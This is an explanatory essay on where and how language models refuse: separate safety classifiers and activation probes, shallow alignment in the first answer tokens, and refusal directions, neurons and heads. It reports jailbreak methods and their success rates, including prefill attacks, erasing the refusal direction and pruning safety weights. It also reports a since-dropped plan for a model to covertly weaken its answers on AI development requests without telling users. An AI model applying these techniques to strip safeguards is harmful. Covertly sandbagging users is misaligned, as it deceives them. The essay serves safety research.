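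So beliefs seem unlikely to have a large effect on everyday prompting, though a smaller one is still possible, especially in what people do after a refusal. To test for it, Yu and colleagues' study would need only modest changes, such as allowing long conversations and recording what each person tried after the first failure. Asking participants about their beliefs beforehand might push them to act out their answers. It would be better to tell a random half that a separate program screens their messages, and the other half that the model has learned to refuse. Both groups would attack the same system.

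## When is there really a separate filter?

The screening program in that proposed experiment could be a real one. Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback*, a guide for programmers, lists six Claude models that include safety classifiers that can decline a request. The filter view is partly true for products like these, but it would be wrong to attribute every refusal to the filter. In some newer designs, the boundary between the filter and the model is also hard to identify.

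### From request to reply

In a typical guarded product, a request passes through three stages:

1. An input classifier scores the request. If the score is above a threshold, the product blocks the request or sends it to a different model.
2. The model writes its reply. Refusal training takes effect here, so the model may decline a request that the classifier let through.
3. An output classifier scores the reply while the model is still writing it, and can cut it off partway. Claude products have worked this way since the Claude 4 models, according to Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals*.

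*SoK* (Wang, Ji and colleagues, 2025), a survey of such guardrails, counts a jailbreak as successful only if it gets past both the guardrail and the model's own training. It therefore uses two measures: the share of attacks that the guardrail lets through, and the share that end in a harmful answer. Suppose an input classifier lets through 20 percent of attacks, and 5 percent of all attacks end in a harmful answer. The model must have stopped three quarters of the attacks that reached it. Someone who saw only the 5 percent figure could credit the whole defense to either the classifier or the model.

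Many classifiers are language models with their own trained behavior, although the word "filter" suggests a list of forbidden terms. Young (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, tested ten downloadable classifiers on 1,445 prompts. The best classified 85.3 percent correctly, but its accuracy was 91.0 percent on prompts from public collections and only 33.8 percent on 145 new ones. Two of the ten sometimes produced harmful content when they were supposed to classify a request, which people who think of a filter as a simple barrier probably don't expect.

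### How much the classifiers stop

In *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), Sharma and colleagues at Anthropic paired an input classifier with an output classifier. They trained both on synthetic examples generated from a written description of permitted and forbidden content. This description is the "constitution" of the title, which is separate from the document that describes Claude's values. When a new threat appears, the developers can revise the constitution and retrain the classifiers without changing the model.

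The 2025 system refused 0.38 percent of real traffic and increased compute use by 23 percent. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) write in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, the company's follow-up, that these figures limited the system's practical use. They compared four systems, starting with their own version of the 2025 design. The second, an "exchange classifier", evaluates each reply together with the request that prompted it. In the third, a classifier that needs little compute screens all traffic and passes about 10 percent to a stronger one. The fourth, meant for everyday use, replaces that first-stage classifier with a monitor that reads the model's activations.

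Red teamers tried to find a universal jailbreak, a single strategy that works on most questions in a dangerous field. They tested their attacks on eight questions related to chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Language models graded the answers against a checklist, and an answer counted as harmful if it scored at least half as well as one from a model without safeguards. An attack that succeeded on more than five of the eight questions counted as a "high-risk vulnerability".

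| System | High-risk vulnerabilities | Red-team queries | Computing cost (2025 design = 100) | Real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 design | 13 | 695,000 | 100 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 150 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage | 5 | 569,000 | 27.8 | 0.036% |
| Everyday system | 1 | 198,000 | 3.5 | 0.050% |

Four attacks on the 2025 design worked on all eight questions, after an average of 27 hours of effort. Nobody found such an attack on the everyday system in about 1,736 hours.

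The drop in added computation is large and easy to believe. If the older design still added 23 percent, the everyday system would add less than 1 percent. The security improvement is less certain because it rests on very few events. If the everyday system were as weak as the 2025 design, red teamers should have found about 3.7 high-risk vulnerabilities in 198,000 queries, and they would find one or none by chance about 12 percent of the time. This calculation treats queries as independent, which they aren't. The systems also guarded different Claude models, and the questions and bounty rules changed partway through the series. Experts outside the bounty program did find universal jailbreaks for the two-stage system, with considerable effort and automated tools, so the result also depends on who does the testing.

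Cunningham and colleagues compare their refusal rate of 0.05 percent with the 0.38 percent from 2025, but their own version of the older design had a rate of only 0.073 percent. All three rates presumably include some requests that should have been refused, so they don't measure wrong refusals.

Even when there is a separate filter, a request that gets past it may not receive the model's best answer, as someone who holds the filter view would expect it to. Two disguises of the kind that evaded the older classifiers cut Claude Opus 4's score on a set of difficult science questions from 74.2 percent to 49 percent with one and 32.3 percent with the other.

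### A filter that reads the model's activations

The monitor in the everyday system is a linear probe. The guarded model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, computes activations at every layer anyway, and the probe reuses them. It multiplies each activation by a learned number, adds up the results, and turns the sum into a probability:

p(harmful | text so far) = σ(W·ψ + b)

Here ψ is the list of activations at the current token, W and b are numbers set when the probe was trained, and σ converts any value to one between 0 and 1. The system averages scores over recent tokens so that a single odd word doesn't trigger it. About 5.5 percent of traffic scores high enough to go to a second classifier, built from Claude Haiku 4.5. The final score combines the probe's score and the classifier's score in nearly equal parts.

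It's unclear whether to call this probe part of the model or a separate filter. As with a filter, its developers could delete W and b without changing the model's weights. But the probe can't work without the model, because its only input is the model's activations. Wang and colleagues classify monitors of this kind as guardrails that act during processing, after those that check the request and before those that check the reply.

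The probe is simple but works surprisingly well. In a test on about 7,000 recorded jailbreak attempts, with Claude Sonnet 4 as the guarded model, about 1.4 percent succeeded against a probe that used every layer. That nearly matched the Haiku-based classifier while using a tiny fraction of the compute. The judgments of the probe and that classifier also overlapped less than those of two ordinary classifiers, and combining the probe with the classifier worked better than using either alone.

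A model can presumably compute signs that an exchange is harmful and still keep answering, since otherwise the probe would add little to refusal training. In a system with such a probe, the decision to stop is made outside the model, using evidence from inside it. Neither folk theory obviously accounts for this arrangement.

### One model, two products

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 in November 2026. Like Fable 5 and Mythos 5, they are "the same underlying model" (Anthropic, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026). Fable has strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards and is open to all users. Mythos lacks those safeguards and is available only to authorized organizations (Gangwar, *Claude Fable 5.2 brings big gains in coding and robotics*, 2026).

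Anthropic's launch announcement for the earlier pair, *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), calls the classifiers "separate AI systems" that prevent the main model from responding. When they detected a request about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, or an attempt to copy the model's abilities into a competitor, Claude Opus 4.8 answered in Fable's place. Anthropic could lift the safeguards one subject at a time. Cyberdefenders got a version without the cybersecurity safeguards, and the company planned one for biologists that would lift the biology and chemistry safeguards but keep the cybersecurity ones.

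In Anthropic's tests, the classifiers kept Fable 5 from making any progress on offensive hacking tasks, which the company says Mythos-class models excel at. Since both products use the same underlying model, the difference must come mainly from the safeguards around it. Few public products allow such a clean comparison of a model with and without its filter.

Anthropic has also changed the filter while keeping the model. After Amazon researchers found a way around Fable 5's safeguards in June, Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in more than 99 percent of cases. The company acknowledges in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that the classifier also flags more harmless coding requests. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company cut biology blocks by about 85 percent in August.

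The shared model behind the classifiers seems to keep some safety of its own when they are removed. Anthropic lists training the model to decline dangerous requests as a separate defense. The company also tested Mythos 5 for misaligned behavior, including cooperation with misuse, and found a low level. That result is the company's own assessment and is not a refusal rate.

The documents describe several kinds of safeguard:

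| Safeguard | What it works on | Where it sits |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal training | The model's weights | Within the model |
| Safety classifiers | Requests and replies | Around the model |
| Activation probe (Sonnet 4.5) | The model's activations | Around the model, but dependent on it |
| Later analysis of misuse | Records of past use | Around the model |
| Fable 5's original limits on AI development work | The prompt, the activations or the weights | Partly within |

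The last row describes a safeguard that Anthropic soon dropped. Willison (2026) quotes the original version of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the safety document for Fable 5 and Mythos 5. According to that version, Fable 5 would limit its own effectiveness on requests about building advanced AI models, without telling the user. The possible methods were changing the prompt, adding "steering vectors" to the activations, and applying a small amount of extra training. In the earlier notation, these alter x, the intermediate computation, and θ, respectively. So a product can detect a type of request and respond by changing how the model itself behaves.

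Fortune (2026) reported a backlash within hours. Anthropic then agreed to switch these users to Opus 4.8 openly, according to Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen*.

### What a chat user can tell

When a guardrail blocks a reply, it may substitute a stock sentence. Wang and colleagues give the example "Sorry, I cannot assist with that", which a model could just as easily have written itself. Anthropic deliberately sets its classifiers to block some requests that are probably harmless, and writes that users experience this "as a model refusing to respond". A user could understandably blame the model's character for such a refusal, even though the classifier caused it.

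Fable 5 makes it easier for users to tell when a separate filter has acted. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5* describes a notice that appears when a classifier hands a request to an Opus model, and a label showing which model answered. But Opus has its own safeguards, so if it also declines, the user has to guess what caused that refusal. The classifiers also check files, search results and stored memories, so the offending text may be something the user never typed. A red teamer could spend an afternoon rewording a prompt when an attachment triggered the classifier.

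Programmers can see more about a refusal than chat users can. Anthropic's *Fable 5 fallback billing guide* explains that classifier blocks and the model's own refusals return the same "refusal" code, but a second field identifies the classifier responsible. That field can be empty. The documentation for testing software from the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) notes that some refusals don't match any named category.

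Without such labels, a red teamer can keep believing a wrong theory through many successful attacks. One who believes in a filter might reword a refused request and get an answer. He concludes that he slipped past the filter, although the model may have interpreted the new wording differently. A colleague who believes in trained character might explain why she needs the information and also get an answer. She thinks she persuaded the model, but an exchange classifier takes the conversation into account, so her explanation may have changed the classifier's score. Both become more confident in their theories, though either could be wrong.

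The company may also change the safeguards between attempts. The Understanding AI writer asked Fable 5 "What is protein?" and the product switched him to a weaker model. By the time he published, the same question got a normal answer. Anyone who had reworded the question in the meantime and got a normal answer would naturally have credited the rewording.

Professional evaluators have a similar problem. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* points out that a score with the classifiers on can go out of date, because Anthropic can retune them at any time, while a score with them off describes a product the public can't use.

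### Nothing in front of a downloaded model

Someone who runs an open-weight model such as DeepSeek-R1 on their own computer knows whether it has a separate filter. They could install a guardrail like those Young tested, but they could also switch it off. Without one, any refusal has to come from the model's training or from a system prompt that they can read and change.

Taken literally, the filter view is therefore false for a downloaded model with nothing added. Refusals may still be easy to remove, as that view holds. Nobody installed a filter in the weights for an attacker to find, though refusal training might have produced something narrow enough to behave like one.

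## Does refusal depend on the first few words of the answer?

*LIMA* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2023) proposed the superficial alignment hypothesis: a model learns almost all its knowledge and abilities in pre-training, and alignment mostly teaches it what style or format to use with people. "Alignment" here means post-training that makes a model behave as its developers intend, including refusal training. If the hypothesis is right, alignment leaves the base model more or less intact, much as the filter view holds.

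Zhou and colleagues based this on how little training a good assistant needs. They trained a base model on only 1,000 examples, and human raters found its answers as good as GPT-4's or better in 43 percent of comparisons. Just 13 of the examples showed the model how to refuse a harmful request. It still responded safely to 80 percent of 30 sensitive test prompts, but to only 6 of the 10 with malicious intent, and it was more likely to fail when that intent was implicit. Thirteen examples can't have taught it what a crime is, so it presumably learned that in pretraining. *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs* went further and reported that base models performed well with prompting alone.

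In *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026) argue that nobody has clearly defined "knowledge" or "capabilities", so the hypothesis's supporters and critics often argue about different things. They suggest measuring how much extra information it takes to get a given score out of a pre-trained model. For some tasks, only 151 kilobytes was enough. They tested mathematics, translation and following instructions, but not refusals.

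### Measuring the change token by token

Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) turned this loose idea into a measurable claim in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*. They argue that refusal training mainly changes the first few tokens of an answer, and call the result shallow safety alignment.

Their measure is KL divergence, a number for how far one set of probabilities departs from another. At each position in the answer,

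D(trained ‖ base) = Σ p_trained(w) · ln[p_trained(w) / p_base(w)]

where the sum runs over every possible next token w. The result is zero if the two models agree exactly.

Suppose an answer could begin with only two words, "Sure" or "Sorry". The base model gives "Sure" a 90 percent probability and "Sorry" 10 percent, and the trained model reverses these probabilities. The divergence is 0.9 × ln 9 + 0.1 × ln(1/9), or about 1.76. Later in the answer, the choice might be between "the" and "a", with the base model at 60 and 40 percent and the trained model at 65 and 35. The divergence there is about 0.005.

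Qi and colleagues paired 330 harmful requests with harmful answers from a jailbroken GPT-3.5. They gave a base model and its safety-trained version the same request and the same first part of the harmful answer, then compared the probabilities each assigned to the next token. They repeated this at each position in the answer for two open-weight models, Meta's Llama-2-7B and Google's Gemma-7B. In both, the probabilities differed much more over the first few tokens than later. Once a harmful answer was under way, the safety-trained version predicted the next token much as the base model did.

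The probability of a whole harmful answer is the probability of its first token times the probability of the rest, given that first token. Training can make this product tiny by pushing the first factor towards zero without changing the second. Such a model can pass a safety test, because anyone who only asks harmful questions and reads the replies will see it behave well.

### Swapping the openings

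If the opening matters this much, changing it should change what follows. Qi and colleagues tried this in both directions.

They made the base models, which had no refusal training, begin their answers with a refusal. The most effective opening, "I apologize, but I cannot", cut the share of harmful answers from 68.6 to 2.1 percent for Llama and from 85.4 to 1.0 percent for Gemma. When the trained versions chose their own openings, 0 and 2.1 percent of their answers were harmful. With only "I apologize", the share was about 14 percent for both base models, perhaps because many apologies lead into a helpful answer. Base models have learned from text that contains many refusals, and text that starts like a refusal usually continues like one.

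The researchers supplied the trained Llama with the start of a harmful answer. This attack, called prefilling, requires enough access to write part of the model's reply. Supplying five tokens raised the attack success rate from near zero to 42.1 percent. The rate was 56.1 percent with 20 tokens and 57.0 percent with 40. Even then, 43 percent of the answers did not get the judge's top harm score, the only score that counted as a success. Either some of the training's effect lasts beyond the opening, or the grading was strict.

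Refusals also open in almost the same way every time. Gu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Decoding One Safety Trigger Token for Balancing Safety and Usability*, gave 50 harmful requests to the trained Llama-2-7B and found that every refusal began with "I". In 96 percent of them, the next words were "cannot fulfill". They built a defense that sets only the first token and lets the model write the rest. On four open-weight models with 7 to 9 billion weights, they report far fewer harmful answers under a range of jailbreaks, with little effect on ordinary use. The result is rather striking, because an answer that begins with "I" doesn't have to be a refusal.

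### Why training stays near the front

Qi and colleagues suggest that refusal depends on the first few words because of how models are trained. People who write sample refusals don't write answers that start out harmful and then turn into refusals. When developers train by reward instead, the model soon starts every reply to a harmful request with a refusal, so training never penalizes what it would have written after a harmful opening.

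Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*, offer a more mathematical explanation. Training corrects a model most where its predictions are poor. After the words "I cannot", even a base model predicts the rest of a refusal fairly well, so there is little to correct. Their proof assumes that the base model is nearly certain of each later word. In the two Llama models they measured, the probability of the exact next token settled at around one half, so they claim support only for a weaker version of the assumption. *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* (2025) adds that early tokens influence every later prediction and so receive corrections from the whole answer.

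Neither explanation has much to do with safety in particular. *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment* (2025) finds that most of what alignment adds to ordinary answers is also concentrated in the first positions. In one example, just beginning with "To find" shifted a model to a more orderly style of solution. A red teamer who treats the importance of the opening as evidence of a safety filter would therefore be reading too much into it.

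### Training a model to recover

Qi and colleagues reasoned that a model could learn to return to a refusal after a bad start. They gave the trained Llama-2-7B further training on 256 harmful requests. Half the time, it saw up to 100 tokens of a harmful answer and then had to refuse. The resulting text breaks off abruptly, in a way hardly anyone would write naturally. They also mixed in harmless requests to keep the model useful.

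| What the attack assumes | Success before | Success after |
|---|---|---|
| The attacker can write the first 5 tokens of the answer | 42.1% | 2.8% |
| The attacker can write the first 40 tokens | 57.0% | 4.5% |
| The attacker can optimize text added to the request | 36.5% | 18.4% |
| The attacker can vary how the model picks its words | 54.9% | 11.3% |

The drop in the first two rows is large but unsurprising, because the model was trained on bad openings more than twice as long as those in the test. The lower rows are better evidence that shallowness was a cause of the weakness, since those attackers don't write the opening themselves. Optimized text still worked about half as often as before, so shallowness can't fully explain why that attack works. The model's win rate on a test of general helpfulness fell slightly, from 51.8 to 49.5 percent.

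In a second experiment, the researchers retrained models on harmful examples. Ordinary retraining raised the attack success rate to 88.9 percent for Llama and 81.6 percent for Gemma. When the researchers strongly penalized changes to the first five tokens and only weakly penalized later ones, the rates were 4.6 and 1.9 percent. This preserved most of the refusals, which strongly suggests that refusal depends heavily on the opening tokens. The defense suits a company that retrains models for its customers, but someone who has downloaded the weights can leave the penalty out.

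Later training methods push the effect deeper into the answer. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) measures how much training suppresses each token of an unsafe answer. Between tokens 20 and 100, average suppression rose from 3.3 with a baseline method to 9.0 with a new one, on a logarithmic scale. If the logarithms are natural, even the baseline made a typical unsafe token about 27 times less likely, so its effect reached well past the opening. *SAVeR$^2$* (2026), a training method for models that reason before they answer, keeps the divergence high throughout the response to harmful requests and low for general requests.

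Lyu and colleagues doubt that depth is the right goal. They found that inserting a short harmful passage into a refusal could make the rest of the answer harmful, even after many tokens of refusal. They argue that a model tends to continue whatever text is already there, so it needs to learn to recover at any point.

### What has changed since 2024

Models newer than Llama-2-7B and Gemma-7B still depend on the opening. Struppek, Gleave and Pelrine (2026), in *Exposing the Systematic Vulnerability of Open-Weight Models to Prefill Attacks*, tested 50 open-weight models with 23 kinds of supplied opening. They used 179 plainly harmful requests and counted an attack as successful only if two separate judges rated the answer strongly harmful. Among the six large recent models they highlight, the best single kind of opening worked on 74 percent of requests for GLM-4.7 and on over 90 percent for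 DeepSeek-R1 and Kimi-K2-Thinking. When an attacker could try every kind, the success rate approached 100 percent for nearly all models and was 75 percent for the most resistant, Qwen3-Next Thinking. Larger models were generally no more resistant than smaller ones.

In those figures, an attacker who uses every opening gets 115 tries at each request. The same number of tries without a supplied opening got harmful answers from DeepSeek-R1 83 percent of the time, so the openings added fairly little for that model.

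*SHALLOWDEFEND* (Ma, Liu and colleagues, October 2026) instead makes use of the shallowness. It has models write a short assessment of what the user wants, then a decision to comply or refuse, and then the reply. The researchers trained Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B by rewarding correct decisions in conversations that build up to a harmful request. The divergence between each model before and after this training spread across the assessment, peaked around the decision instead of at the opening words, and faded during the reply.

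With a reward based only on the decision, the average share of safe replies rose from 59.9 to 90.4 percent for Llama and from 46.1 to 93.4 percent for Qwen. The decision mattered more than the assessment before it. When Ma and colleagues left out the decision, Llama did worse against attacks written by people than it had with no defense. The training also made the models refuse more harmless requests that sound dangerous. On one test of such requests, refusals rose from 10.0 to 20.4 percent for Llama and from 7.2 to 26.4 percent for Qwen. The attacks followed fixed scripts, so no attacker could adapt to the new format.

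An early decision about whether to refuse closely resembles the checkpoint in the filter view, because it controls the rest of the answer. But the same weights produce both the decision and the reply, so nobody could remove one and keep the other.

The required answer format can also suppress a refusal. In *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal*, Epifantsev, Antipova and colleagues (2026) tested the same two models on 3,668 multiple-choice questions about hazardous biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. Both models almost never refused these questions, even the ones they usually refused when the options were removed. The researchers traced this to the instruction to reply with a single letter. On questions that Llama usually refused in open form, that instruction cut the probability of its usual first refusal word from about 0.5 to 0.05. Qwen behaved similarly.

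This fits the 2024 finding, since a reply that has to start with a letter can't start with the usual "I cannot". It isn't independent confirmation, because the researchers measured only the first token of the multiple-choice reply and so couldn't see whether a refusal might have come later. When they disabled the parts of Llama that most favored the answer letters, the probability of the refusal word rose from under 1 percent to about 5 percent. The same intervention didn't bring refusals back in Qwen. For people who run safety tests, this means that a multiple-choice score indicates what a model knows but is weak evidence of whether it would refuse.

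Reasoning about safety before answering doesn't fully solve the problem either. *Strong but Brittle* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2025) describes attacks that succeeded more than 90 percent of the time on OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss models.

### The start of the answer is not the start of the network

All this evidence concerns where in the *answer* refusal training has its effect, not where in the *network* the refusal is computed. The model uses all its layers to produce every token, including the first, so a change in the first token could come from one layer or many, and the token alone doesn't show which. KL divergence has the same limitation because it compares only output probabilities.

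So shallow alignment doesn't show that safety sits only in the layers near the network's output. *Represented but misread* (2026), which examines how models judge texts, not how they refuse, found that post-training had also changed weights in the early layers. To locate refusal, researchers have to examine or alter the network's components and activations, for instance by looking for a "refusal direction" that separates refused requests from answered ones.

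Apart from the survey of 50 models, the measurements above come mostly from open-weight models with 7 to 9 billion weights. The divergence test needs the trained model, its base version and the probability of every token, and companies with closed frontier models rarely give outsiders any of these. Chen and colleagues tried two of their attacks on three closed models, and average harm scores ranged from 14 out of 100 for Claude Opus 4.8 to 42 for GPT-5.4-nano. However, the test used only 100 requests, and it measured how harmful the answers were, not where in them the training acts.

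Even if the closed models turned out to be just as shallow, the weakness would be harder to exploit. A person at a chat window can't write the start of the model's reply, and if the product has an output classifier, it keeps scoring the text long after the opening words.

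## Is refusal concentrated inside the network or spread through it?

To find out which parts of a network produce refusals, researchers interfere with it while it runs. They switch a part off, force it to an unusual value or copy it into another model, then count refusals again. Some papers trace refusal to a single direction or a single neuron, while others find it in many places. Much of this apparent conflict arises because the experiments changed different things.

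### The refusal direction

For each token, a chat model keeps a running total in the form of a list of numbers, usually a few thousand. Each layer reads the list and adds its own results to the numbers. We can treat the list as a point in a space with that many dimensions. A direction in this space is a fixed pattern of change across the whole list, such as raising the first number a little and lowering the second a lot. Many researchers think models represent concepts as directions, with one for whether a text is cheerful, say, and another for its language.

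Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, looked for a direction that controls refusal. They gave each model 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions and subtracted one average from the other:

r = average ψ on harmful instructions − average ψ on harmless instructions

Here ψ is the list of activations at one layer, read just after the user's instruction, and r is the refusal direction. Every layer and token position gives a slightly different r, so the researchers tried them all on a small separate set of prompts and kept the one that controlled refusal best without changing much else.

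r is a difference between two averages, and it could reflect the fact that harmful and harmless requests also differ in vocabulary and subject. Arditi and colleagues therefore ran two tests. They first erased the direction, setting the activations' component along r to zero at every layer and token, to see whether the models need it to refuse. Models that had refused nearly all of 100 harmful requests then refused far fewer. The researchers then added r at one layer while the models read 100 harmless instructions, to see whether the direction is enough to cause a refusal. The models began to refuse those too. Gemma 7B, for example, declined to list the health benefits of yoga, saying yoga could be dangerous. The tests covered 13 open-weight chat models from five families, with 1.8 to 72 billion weights.

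The researchers also showed that permanently editing the weights has exactly the same effect as erasing the direction while the model runs. They tested the edit on 159 harmful requests from a standard benchmark. The table gives the percentage of requests that got harmful answers.

| Model | No attack | Direction erased, default system prompt | Direction erased, no system prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
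| Llama-2 7B | 0.0 | 22.6 | 79.9 |
| Llama-2 13B | 0.5 | 6.9 | 61.0 |
| Llama-2 70B | 0.0 | 4.4 | 62.9 |
| Qwen 7B | 7.0 | 79.2 | 74.8 |
| Qwen 14B | 9.5 | 84.3 | 74.8 |
| Qwen 72B | 8.5 | 78.0 | 79.2 |

Llama-2's default system prompt contains explicit safety instructions, while Qwen's is minimal, but tests by Arditi and colleagues suggested that the wording alone doesn't explain the difference between the models. With their system prompt, the larger Llama-2 models rarely gave harmful answers even after the refusal direction was removed. So a model can still end up not helping without that direction.

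### Three layers and one direction

An invented example shows why the 2024 result doesn't settle whether refusal is concentrated. Suppose a model has three layers. When the model reads a harmful request, the layers add 0.5, 0.7 and 0.8 along the refusal direction, and the model refuses if the total is above 1.0.

| What the experimenter does | Total | Does the model refuse? |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 2.0 | Yes |
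| Disables the first layer | 1.5 | Yes |
| Disables the second layer | 1.3 | Yes |
| Disables the third layer | 1.2 | Yes |
| Erases the direction | 0 | No |

Refusal in this model is spread across the layers but concentrated in one direction. Someone who disables one layer at a time will conclude that refusal is spread through the network, because the model still refuses when any single layer is missing. Erasing the direction removes refusal completely, so someone who tries that instead will conclude that refusal is concentrated.

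Erasing "a single direction" is also a bigger intervention than it sounds, because it removes part of every layer's contribution. Arditi and colleagues erased the direction throughout the network, but they needed to add it at only one layer.

Neither folk theory describes this small model well. Every layer contributes to refusal and none is a removable filter, yet a single operation removes refusal.

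### More than one direction

Averaging produces only one direction for each layer and position, even if others would also work. In *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025) instead started with a random direction and adjusted it step by step until adding more of it made refusals more likely, and erasing it stopped refusals of harmful requests without changing answers to harmless ones. The directions they found controlled refusal about as well as the averaged one. On a test of whether models repeat common falsehoods, erasing them reduced accuracy by 40 percent less, on average, than erasing the averaged direction.

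They also found cones of directions that work. A cone contains every direction made by mixing a few basic ones in positive amounts. Models from the Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 families all had cones with up to five basic directions at right angles to one another. The larger Qwen models could support more of these directions than the smaller ones. But some directions within a cone worked better than others, and the weakest got worse as the researchers added dimensions.

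Five directions at right angles aren't necessarily five separate mechanisms. Wollschläger and colleagues showed that erasing one direction could weaken another in later layers even when the two were at right angles. A later layer may use one signal to produce the next, so that removing either one prevents the refusal.

So the researchers looked for directions that don't affect one another anywhere in the network. They found several, though the later ones tended to be less effective. In Gemma 2 2B, erasing several at once worked better than erasing one, and erasing four or more worked better than erasing the averaged direction. Erasing just one still had an effect, which it would not have had if the others were complete backups, so each direction probably supplies part of what is needed to trigger a refusal. The researchers note that they trained all the directions on the same target answers,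 which may have hidden more distinct mechanisms.

Models also refuse for reasons unrelated to harm, such as when a question is missing information. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (Joad, Hawasly and colleagues, 2026) computed a separate direction for each of 11 kinds of refusal in three models with 7 to 9 billion weights. The kinds included refusals to help with crimes, to give professional advice, to answer questions that treat the model as a person, and to answer harmless questions that sound dangerous. The paper compared directions by their cosine, which is 1 for two identical directions and 0 for two at right angles. In Gemma-2-9B, the cosine was typically between 0.4 and 0.6, and it was close to 0 for a few pairs.

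Although these directions differ, they had similar effects when Joad and colleagues added them to Gemma. The unaltered model refused half the harmful and half the harmless prompts in a set of 200. With any of the 11 directions added, it refused at least 92 percent of both. The refusals differed in style. For example, the direction for questions that treat the model as a person made Gemma stress that it wasn't human, and the one for incomplete questions produced short expressions of confusion.

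The paper compares this to a single control knob. That comparison calls for caution, because a model pushed hard enough will refuse nearly everything, and then any two directions that work at all look alike. Weaker settings showed the same trade-off between wanted and unwanted refusals. Qwen-7B was an exception, as the direction for incomplete questions left its refusal rates almost unchanged, at 50 and 47 percent.

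Removing a direction revealed more differences between kinds of refusal than adding one. When Joad and colleagues erased the direction for harmful requests, refusals on safety grounds fell sharply, but the models still refused roughly 30 to 50 percent of requests of four other kinds, such as incomplete questions and tasks beyond the model's abilities. In another test, on a shared set of refused prompts, erasing a general safety direction turned only 2 to 14 percent of refusals into answers, depending on the model. This small effect is hard to reconcile with the sharp drop in the first test, so it's uncertain how much refusal the safety direction accounts for.

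Another result partly supports the idea of a single direction. The researchers computed a direction from a mixture of all 11 kinds of refusal, and erasing it turned 70 to 87 percent of the refusals in that pool into answers. Geometry helps explain how one direction can do this when the 11 differ so much. If 11 directions all have a cosine of 0.5 with one another, each has a cosine of about 0.74 (the square root of 6/11) with their average. Joad and colleagues found a similar overlap when they broke the activations down into simpler features. All kinds of refusal shared a small core of features, and each had some of its own.

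### Weights that matter and weights that changed

Wei, Huang and colleagues (2024) made an early attempt to find refusal in a model's weights, rather than its activations, in *Assessing the Brittleness of Safety Alignment via Pruning and Low-Rank Modifications*. They scored each weight in two Llama-2 chat models for its importance to refusing and to ordinary tasks, then deleted weights that mattered for refusing but not much for the ordinary tasks. In the smaller model, deleting less than 3 percent of the weights raised attack success close to 100 percent, both for plain harmful requests and under two kinds of attack. Average accuracy on six ordinary tests stayed above 50 percent, compared with 58 percent before.

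Three percent of seven billion weights is about 200 million, so refusal was hardly confined to a tiny spot. The method also deliberately spared the weights that matter for other tasks. When Wei and colleagues deleted the weights most important to refusing without sparing any, accuracy fell to about 35 percent. That makes sense, because recognizing a request as fraud and declining it requires understanding it first. The 3 percent are better described as the weights one can delete without ruining the model than as all the weights it uses to refuse.

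Freezing important weights didn't preserve refusal, either. Wei and colleagues froze nearly half of a model's weights, starting with those most important to safety, and then trained it further on 50 harmless examples. Attack success rose to 91 percent, the same as when no weights were frozen. The researchers suspect that the training created new routes around the old mechanism.

Zong and colleagues copied weights from a safety-trained model into its counterpart without safety training. For one pair of models, they collected 100 harmful requests that the safety-trained model refused and the other answered. Copying all the feed-forward weights produced 61 refusals, and copying all the attention weights produced 8. Copying the whole network would produce 100 by construction, so some refusals must depend on more than one kind of weight. The model that received the feed-forward weights also refused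 33 of 100 harmless requests, compared with 2 for the model that received the attention weights.

The researchers then copied feed-forward weights in blocks of four layers, adding whichever block helped most at each step. Layers 8 to 11 came first in all six searches, which covered two pairs of models and three sets of requests, but some of the margins were very narrow. In one search the block produced no refusals and was chosen on a tie-break. It produced one refusal out of 30 in another search and two out of 30 in a third. The larger test, with 100 requests, is better evidence, but even there the block produced only 13 refusals by itself, and the runner-up produced 11.

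Blocks produced many more refusals together than alone. The second block that the larger search chose produced at most 7 refusals by itself, but 29 with the first. A threshold would have this effect. In the three-layer example, giving an untrained model one trained layer would never get it above 1.0, but giving it any two would. A threshold can't explain everything Zong and colleagues found, because adding a block sometimes reduced refusals, in one case from 8 out of 30 to 4. Still, their results suggest that testing parts one at a time can make each look unimportant.

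### Fifty heads or one neuron

The attention part of each layer contains several attention heads, which each copy particular kinds of information from one token to another. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just A Few Attention Heads*, ranked the heads by how much each contributed along the refusal direction and disabled the highest-ranked ones. With 50 of its 1,024 heads disabled, Llama-3 8B began to give detailed answers to requests it had refused. The same few heads ranked near the top for different requests, mostly in the middle and later layers.

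Some of the lost refusals may reflect general damage. Models became incoherent when Huang and colleagues disabled around 200 heads. With 100 heads disabled, an older Qwen model answered 4 percent of requests by saying it wasn't sure what the user meant, and with 200 disabled, it did so for 46 percent. The ranking also assumes that the refusal direction matters, so this result isn't independent of the one from 2024. The new finding is that, for a given request, a modest number of heads contribute much of the signal along that direction.

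Disabling attention heads can stop refusals even though copying attention weights into another model creates few. Disabling a part tests whether the model needs it, while copying it tests whether safety training changed it in a way that matters. A model may need certain heads to carry the signs of a harmful request to the end of the prompt, even if safety training hardly altered them. The same model without safety training would already have heads that do this job, so copying them over would add little.

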